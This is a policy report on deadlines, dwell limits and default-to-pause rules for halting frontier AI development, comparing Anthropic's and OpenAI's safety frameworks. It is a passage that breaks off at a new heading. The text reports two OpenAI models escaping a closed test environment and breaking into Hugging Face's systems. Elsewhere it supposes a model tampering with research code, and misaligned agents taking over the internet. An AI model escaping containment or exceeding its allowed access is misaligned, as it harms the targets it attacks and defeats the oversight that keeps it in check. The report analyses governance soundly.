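# Deadlines, time limits and default-to-pause rules for AI halts

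## How AI halts are put off, and four rules against it

An AI halt is a stop to the training, internal use or release of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A halt may cover one company or many. Many plans are conditional. They name a trigger, usually a dangerous capability such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and require a halt if a model reaches it before adequate safeguards are ready. AI companies have put such conditions into their own safety policies, and researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed others for national law and treaties.

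When a trigger's condition is met, work usually goes on until somebody concludes that it has been met and orders a halt, which will cost a great deal of money. Deferral, meaning the putting off of a halt whose trigger a model has met or is about to meet, can therefore happen through inaction alone. Four kinds of rule are meant to prevent this. The first limits the time spent at an intermediate level of danger, the second sets a date by which the developer must show that its model is safe, the third puts expiry dates on exemptions, and the fourth brings in stricter measures automatically when safeguards are late. Regulators of banks, drugs and hazardous waste have worked under rules like these for decades, but they have hardly been tried for AI.

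### If-then commitments and trigger ladders

Most conditional plans are built from if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary to ensure that. In the primer's worked example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise.

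Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. A developer who cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

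People who disagree about the danger can still agree on if-then commitments, which is part of their appeal. Those who expect the capability soon get protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the spread of companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first companies published theirs in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats if-then commitments as a key part of these policies. It describes a common sequence in which the developer tests a model's capabilities, adds safeguards, and then analyses the remaining risk or writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that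 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A trigger ladder is a series of triggers, each with stricter consequences than the one before, that ends in a halt. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, for example, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. It could keep developing a model that scored high, but had to stop developing one that scored critical.

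Deferral matters most at the middle levels. Under that framework, a developer whose model reached "high" could keep it in-house and build on it, with no deadline for finishing the safeguards required for release. Well-designed triggers go off when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it has clearly arrived, so that the developer has time to finish the safeguards. Early delays look harmless because they use up this buffer first, so they are easy to grant.

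### How a triggered halt gets deferred

A developer can say that the evidence is inconclusive, and often it will be. In the Carnegie example, settling the matter would require novices to try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology. Failure on these is good evidence that a model is well short of the tripwire, but success is ambiguous because the real task is harder and the model may have memorised similar problems. According to the primer, nobody will probably ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

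Better access does not necessarily resolve this. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

People acting in good faith can keep asking for one more test. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2024, came close to allowing this explicitly. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or adopt additional protocols, such as a more precise evaluation. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns of the danger in waiting for agreement. By the time everyone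 accepts that AI has reached a milestone such as fully automated software engineering, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

The overseer, or the company itself, can also grant more time for the safeguards, which may be late for honest reasons. In 2024 the Carnegie primer called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. Security for model weights depends on many separate practices, and a failure in any one can undermine the rest. Each request for another few months may well be reasonable on its own.

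Some policies do not even require a request. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon promised not to deploy a model beyond a critical threshold until it had appropriate safeguards, but did not commit to pausing development. It was also unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company. The wait for safeguards under a promise like this can last for years.

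A waiver is permission to continue without meeting a requirement. In AI, the usual reason for one is competition. The Carnegie primer suggests that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses", which would free a company from its commitments if a rival that hadn't made them came close to building a more capable model. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another laboratory passed or neared a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

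There is a real argument for waiving a halt while a careless rival is close behind. If only careful developers stop, careless ones take the lead and the halt may add very little safety. But a race normally has a careless rival close behind, so a waiver that lasts as long as the rival does may never end.

Finally, companies write their own voluntary policies and can rewrite them. They often have good reasons to do so. The Carnegie primer calls the whole field a matter of "experimenting and prototyping", and OpenAI marked its first framework "Beta". A threshold set in 2023 may well measure the wrong thing three years later. But outsiders will struggle to tell a correction from an evasion, particularly if the change comes just as a model nears the threshold. Governments can also rewrite their rules, and the AI Futures Project lists a government's change of mind among the reasons a plan to slow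 down later may fail.

### Four rules that limit deferral

A dwell limit is the longest time a developer may stay at a rung with its safeguards incomplete before a stricter consequence applies. On OpenAI's old ladder, such a rule might give a developer 90 days at "high" to finish the safeguards. If they were still incomplete on day 91, the consequences of "critical" would apply and development would stop, even if the model's capabilities had not reached that level. US law sets a similar limit for banks whose capital has almost run out. No published AI proposal appears to set a dwell limit at an intermediate rung, so the idea's track record comes from other fields.

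A dwell limit takes away a developer's permission when it runs out, whereas a waiting period grants one. A waiting period is the minimum time before a developer may put a new model to a given use. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary waiting period of 14 days in November 2026. A waiting period can slow development, but once it ends, a company with unfinished safeguards may go ahead unless some other rule stops it.

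A burden-shifting deadline is a date by which the developer must show safety or lose permission to continue. It counters the argument that the evidence is too inconclusive to justify a halt, because doubt now counts against the developer. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes the burden without a fixed date. A developer could release a frontier model only after an independent body had found that it met a defined standard, so the planned release serves as the deadline. A company that kept its model for internal use could presumably put off the audit indefinitely. A full burden-shifting deadline would set a date after which internal use and further training also required a favourable finding.

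A sunset clause ends a waiver on a set date unless somebody renews it. In Anthropic's competition clause, it might let the company work under lowered safeguards for 90 days, after which the original requirements would return. Anthropic could still renew the exemption, but it would have to show again that the rival was still ahead and still careless, and someone would have to take responsibility for each renewal.

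With automatic escalation, the next, stricter consequence applies without a new decision. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme, works this way. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work, and they all resume only after meeting safety conditions.

The trigger could also be a missed safeguard milestone, meaning a protective measure that is not in place by its date. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves less for building new models. The project notes that at 100%, the requirement amounts to a pause. A rule could raise the share from 70% to 100% on the day a milestone is missed, although the project does not combine its proposals this way.

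Any of the four becomes a default-to-pause rule if development stops when the time runs out and nobody has acted. But none of them does much to stop a developer from rewriting the rule itself. A company that can amend its dwell limit on day 89 is not really bound by it. Preventing this takes a statute, a contract or some other arrangement that the developer cannot change alone.

### Five questions to ask of any clock

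1. What starts it? A calendar date arrives whether anyone likes it or not. A finding that a model has reached a rung needs somebody to make the finding, and a developer can then delay the clock by disputing the tests.
2. How long does it run? The period has to bear some relation to the speed of AI progress and to the time that safeguards take. An impossibly short limit invites extensions. For a halt in one country, foreign competition matters too: the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped.
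3. What happens if nobody acts? This is the default outcome. Sometimes the text does not say, and then work generally continues.
4. Who may extend it, and how often? With unlimited extensions a deadline is only a schedule of meetings. It also matters whether the person who grants them would suffer from the halt.
5. Who carries out the default outcome? A date cannot switch off a data centre. Somebody has to withdraw the permission, check that training has stopped and punish a developer who carries on. The AI Futures Project would give the checking to auditors with extensive access inside the companies, and enforcement to the government.

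### Why the default matters

The default outcome determines which side has to persuade decision-makers to act. If development continues when nobody acts, those who want a halt have to persuade a regulator, a board or a group of governments to order one, while their opponents need only prevent agreement. If development stops by default, the developer has to make the case for continuing.

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. If the institutes cannot agree, there is no pause. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, disagreement about whether the safety conditions hold would keep a pause in force once it had begun, but a dispute over whether the model failed its evaluations could prevent the pause from beginning.

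A toy calculation shows how much the default can matter. Suppose a regulator reviews a developer every 90 days, and the politics are so divided that it has only a 20% chance of agreeing on any departure from the default. If the default is to continue, the probability that the developer is still at work after four reviews is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the default is to stop, the developer needs four favourable decisions in a row, and the probability is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. The 20% is invented, and real reviews are not independent, since a regulator that has granted one extension may well find the next one easier to grant.

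None of this makes stopping the right default in every case. A default of stopping will sometimes halt a safe model, and the lost benefits are hard to estimate in advance. A regulator who wants to avoid a halt may also accept a weak safety case the day before the deadline, which puts a false assurance on record. Experience in other fields offers some evidence of how often these things happen.

### Four extensions of 90 days

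Suppose a developer's model reaches a middle rung where release is forbidden but development may continue, and its safeguards are not ready. The overseer grants 90 days to finish them, then extends the deadline by 90 days three times, so the developer spends 360 days at the rung. A 90-day dwell limit with no extensions would have ended the stay after the first period.

The time horizon is a common yardstick for how much AI can change in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. It describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling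 about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Days at the rung | Growth in time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 90 | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 180 | 3.1-fold | 84 hours |
| 270 | 5.5-fold | 149 hours |
| 360 | 9.8-fold | 263 hours |

The four extensions allow the length of tasks that the developer's models can complete to grow roughly tenfold, compared with about 1.8-fold under the single limit. With the extensions, the models would go from tasks that take an expert most of a 40-hour working week to tasks that take six or seven weeks. This assumes that the developer keeps pace with the general trend. If the rung also froze training, only the models of the developer's competitors would improve.

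The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were up to 10% shorter or longer, growth over the four extensions would be between eightfold and thirteenfold.

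However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship was close to regular. If it is also regular for tasks of several weeks, the tenfold rise in the example would be large.

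Time horizon measures capability, not risk. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart of time horizons does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous, and better safeguards could make it safer than its predecessor. But the safeguards in this example were already late for a model that could do 27-hour tasks. If the developer has trained successors in the meantime, those safeguards now have to work on a model that can do 263-hour tasks.

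## Pause clauses in the Anthropic and OpenAI safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised in their own policies to stop developing a model under certain conditions. Both promises came close to applying in 2026. By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy so that any duty to pause depends mostly on its competitors. OpenAI paused part of its work on a new model and said it would rewrite its policy too.

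### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had to have each level's protective measures ready before going further. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

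A test result would trigger the pause. Anthropic had to test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, including at least every three months. The tests had to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) away from those capabilities. The safeguards had no deadline, but Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one, so it would know what counted as ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

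The testing interval was the closest thing to a deadline in the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain could not establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these problems had created minimal risk at most. The delay itself was minor, but Anthropic could lengthen the interval without approval from a regulator or any other outside authority.

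Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened the rules for applying it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the changes. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. Version 1.0 had automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Under version 2.0, this ability only prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought it warranted ASL-3 at the level first envisaged.

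Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed interim measures when a model needed safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards but were quicker to set up. For example, Anthropic might block certain answers or keep the model's weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security reached the required standard. Although the policy required a pause in this case, it set no limit on how long interim measures could last.

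By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. In the changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, so the original promise would have fallen due almost immediately.

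Eight days before that release, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which insider theft would not much affect. The argument is plausible and the change was small, but Anthropic eased a requirement just before a model had to meet it.

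### The 2026 rewrite

In early 2026 Anthropic found it hard to apply its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy containing the threshold.

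Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) the most significant update to the policy so far. The old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. The recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others don't. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

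Two commitments to delay remain, and both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
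- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, as is normal in a race. Anthropic also concedes that it will often have to judge which situation it is in without enough information to be sure.

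The competition clause in Anthropic's earlier policy kept a pause in place unless Anthropic could point to a careless rival. Under version 3, Anthropic has no duty to pause unless it has good evidence that no rival is careless. If Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, the default is now to continue rather than pause.

The policy still sets deadlines, but nearly all of them are for documents. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. When an external review is required, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent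 body that helps choose the board, which makes them answerable for the exception. The approval does not expire, but Anthropic revisits the question in the next Risk Report.

Anthropic also sets safeguard milestones in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If it had missed the deadline, it would have had to report the failure in its next Risk Report, but development would have continued.

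After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. This covers decisions such as the six-week delay to its next frontier model, which Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

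### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Either of two developments would meet the threshold for automating AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI, provided the trend looks likely to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

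Anthropic changed this definition twice in 2026. In April it specified that the definition refers to a doubling of overall progress, not of researchers' productivity. It described the April edits as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some of the changes to this threshold were substantive. In July it excluded cases in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

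The choice of measure matters a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress in capabilities through software alone. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so algorithmic improvements would have to come two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model the figure is squared, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. A threshold set at a doubling of researchers' productivity would presumably have been reached much earlier.

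Evaluators disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from the public evidence that it had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the line, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the margin was narrow. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by July.

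On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, and acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind research. But outsiders could not check the forecast because some of the supporting evidence was confidential.

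Once Anthropic has met the threshold, its own plans call for doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, and systematically testing its models' alignment. None of these measures stops development. According to the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as the newest.

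### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began in December 2023 with four risk levels. An April 2025 revision kept two of them, High and Critical, and applied them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

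If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The wording shows that OpenAI had not written those standards in advance. Anthropic once promised to define the next level before reaching it. OpenAI made no such promise, but its rule also gives it a reason to write the standards early, because work is supposed to stay stopped until they are written. The company also has a reason to write standards that are easy to meet, and no outside body has to approve them.

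The framework sets no deadline for finishing the safeguards at either the High or Critical level. A developer whose model has reached High can keep training it towards Critical, as it could under the 2023 version.

OpenAI also has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only under these conditions:

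1. It must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen.
2. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause is narrower than Anthropic's current policy, since OpenAI's requirements stand until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival is careless. But it has no end date, and OpenAI doesn't have to restore the old requirements if the rival improves or drops out of the race. Being "more protective" than a very careless competitor is also easy, so the main constraint is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

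### The dispute over Critical

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

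In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had graded High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports the argument over whether the unreleased model was Critical. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it "looks awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the framework's text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

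Johnson also pointed out how OpenAI might dispute it. For instance, the flaws that the models used may not have covered "all severity levels", and a break-in at one company does not prove that a model could do the same to many critical systems. The alternative test, a new attack from a general goal, seems to fit the incident better, but the argument would then be about whether the attack was new and the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models had met the standard. It said it was conducting a review and promised to take the results to its internal safety bodies under the framework.

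A similar dispute arose in February over the safeguards for models graded High. Critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model graded High in cybersecurity, without the required protections in case a model worked against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to operate alone for long periods, which the model had not shown. The models in the July incident reportedly operated alone for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

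### OpenAI's partial pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own statement. The company tightened its security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

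OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The pause affected work meant for deployment. A significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused, as did OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company would first do smaller training runs to gather evidence that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI gave no date for resuming the large run.

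OpenAI lost training time, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. A voluntary trigger can evidently make a company stop some of its work, at least when the public is watching closely.

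It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule. The framework calls for a halt to further development, but OpenAI let development continue wherever the new controls were in place. The framework's wording would allow OpenAI to argue that a model which might be Critical has not yet reached Critical. It would also allow OpenAI to argue that by setting out stricter controls it had specified the standards, which is all the rule requires before work resumes.

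OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company thought a document dating mostly from 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is probably true, but revising the rule just when it might have applied is also a clear example of the deferral problem. The revision could make the emergency controls permanent requirements, or it could move the threshold.

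### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that the previous section cited on Amazon, compared twelve companies' policies with established practice in other dangerous industries. Its 65 criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52%.

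One criterion in the assessment was whether a company would pause development if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed, and stay paused until it could. Many companies were weak on this, and nearly all failed to state clearly which capabilities would make them pause. The assessment also distinguished a promise to specify safeguards from a promise to show that they work. OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities is an example of the first, because the halt could end once the standards are written, before anyone has tested whether the safeguards meet them.

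The scores rate only the companies' written policies, which may not match their conduct. OpenAI held back its largest run in August 2026 although its policy arguably did not require it to, and a company with a perfect policy could ignore it. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so Anthropic's score applies to a version that still contained a general commitment to pause.

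### The case for flexibility

Both companies argue that the science is not mature enough for fixed rules. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or trigger too early. It came to regard a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid". Its difficulty in applying its research threshold supports this argument. Experts with access to confidential data could not say whether the acceleration had reached a factor of 2, and a rule that stopped a large company at 2.00 but not at 1.97 would be hard to defend.

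But uncertain tests also make a flexible rule easier to evade. If the evidence can support either answer, the outcome depends on who decides and what happens when there is doubt. Under both frameworks, the company decides, even though a pause would hurt its own business.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses and the rest do not, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's case for safety, but no company can create such a system by amending its own policy.

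Yet Anthropic said, when it gave this reason, that the situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the general commitment and used the existing exception, perhaps with an expiry date, if a careless rival appeared. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. That second conclusion goes too far, given OpenAI's partial pause a few months later, but the rewrite did show that a company can withdraw a promise to pause before it has to keep it.

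### The five questions applied

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, framework as of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A finding that a model is highly capable, plus good evidence about competitors | A finding that a model has reached Critical |
| How long does it run? | Until Anthropic can argue that risk is contained, loses its lead or matches its competitors | Until OpenAI has specified standards for Critical |
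| What happens if nobody acts? | Development continues | Development continues until OpenAI makes the finding, then stays halted until the standards exist |
| Who may extend or relax it? | Anthropic's leadership, with approval from the board and the Trust in some cases | OpenAI's leadership, under its conditions on careless rivals |
| Who carries out the default outcome? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Neither framework contains a dwell limit or a date by which the company must show safety. OpenAI's comes closer to a default-to-pause rule, because once the company has declared a model Critical, development stays stopped if the company does nothing. But the framework gave OpenAI no deadline for deciding whether the models involved in the Hugging Face incident were Critical, and about four weeks after the company disclosed the incident, its formal review was still pending. A rule could close this gap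 by treating a model as Critical if the company has not shown otherwise within, say, 14 days of a serious incident.

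## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Under the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, development continues until the company concludes that its model is dangerous. A waiting period applies to every new model above a certain standard, whether or not the company finds it dangerous. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period for all frontier companies, alongside the shorter one that Anthropic is trying itself.

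Amodei had been arguing since September for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier capabilities. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how far a group of misaligned agents might go. Amodei worried that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

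*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, the fourth of which includes the waiting period. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI seems possible.

### How the proposed wait would work

AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently, and Amodei does not want to forbid that. The danger is that a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. The waiting period is meant to separate the two cases. Under the proposal, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve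 future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

During the 60-to-90-day wait, the new model could not design training experiments or write code for its successor, but the company could sell it to customers, subject to the other safety rules. The company's people and older models would continue the research. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the legal framework would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

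When the period ends, the company may use the new model to help build its successor, and nobody has to show that this is safe. Suppose testers see signs on day 55 that the model is tampering with research code, and on day 60 they are still arguing about what the signs mean. The restriction lifts the next morning unless the agency steps in. If the pause instead lasted until the developer showed that this use was safe, it would stay in force while the testers argued.

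The agency's power to lengthen the wait does not change this default. An extension usually delays a restriction, but here it prolongs one, so the developer benefits if the agency is too slow or divided to extend the wait. Amodei would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. But someone would first have to establish that risk, which would bring back the disputes over evidence that a waiting period avoids.

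### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training ends before using any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security teams may use the model during that time. Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

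The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

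The pretraining delay is stricter in one respect than the 14-day wait, which ends regardless of what the company has learned. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. However, Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, and it has not committed to a public standard that an outsider could check.

### When the clock starts

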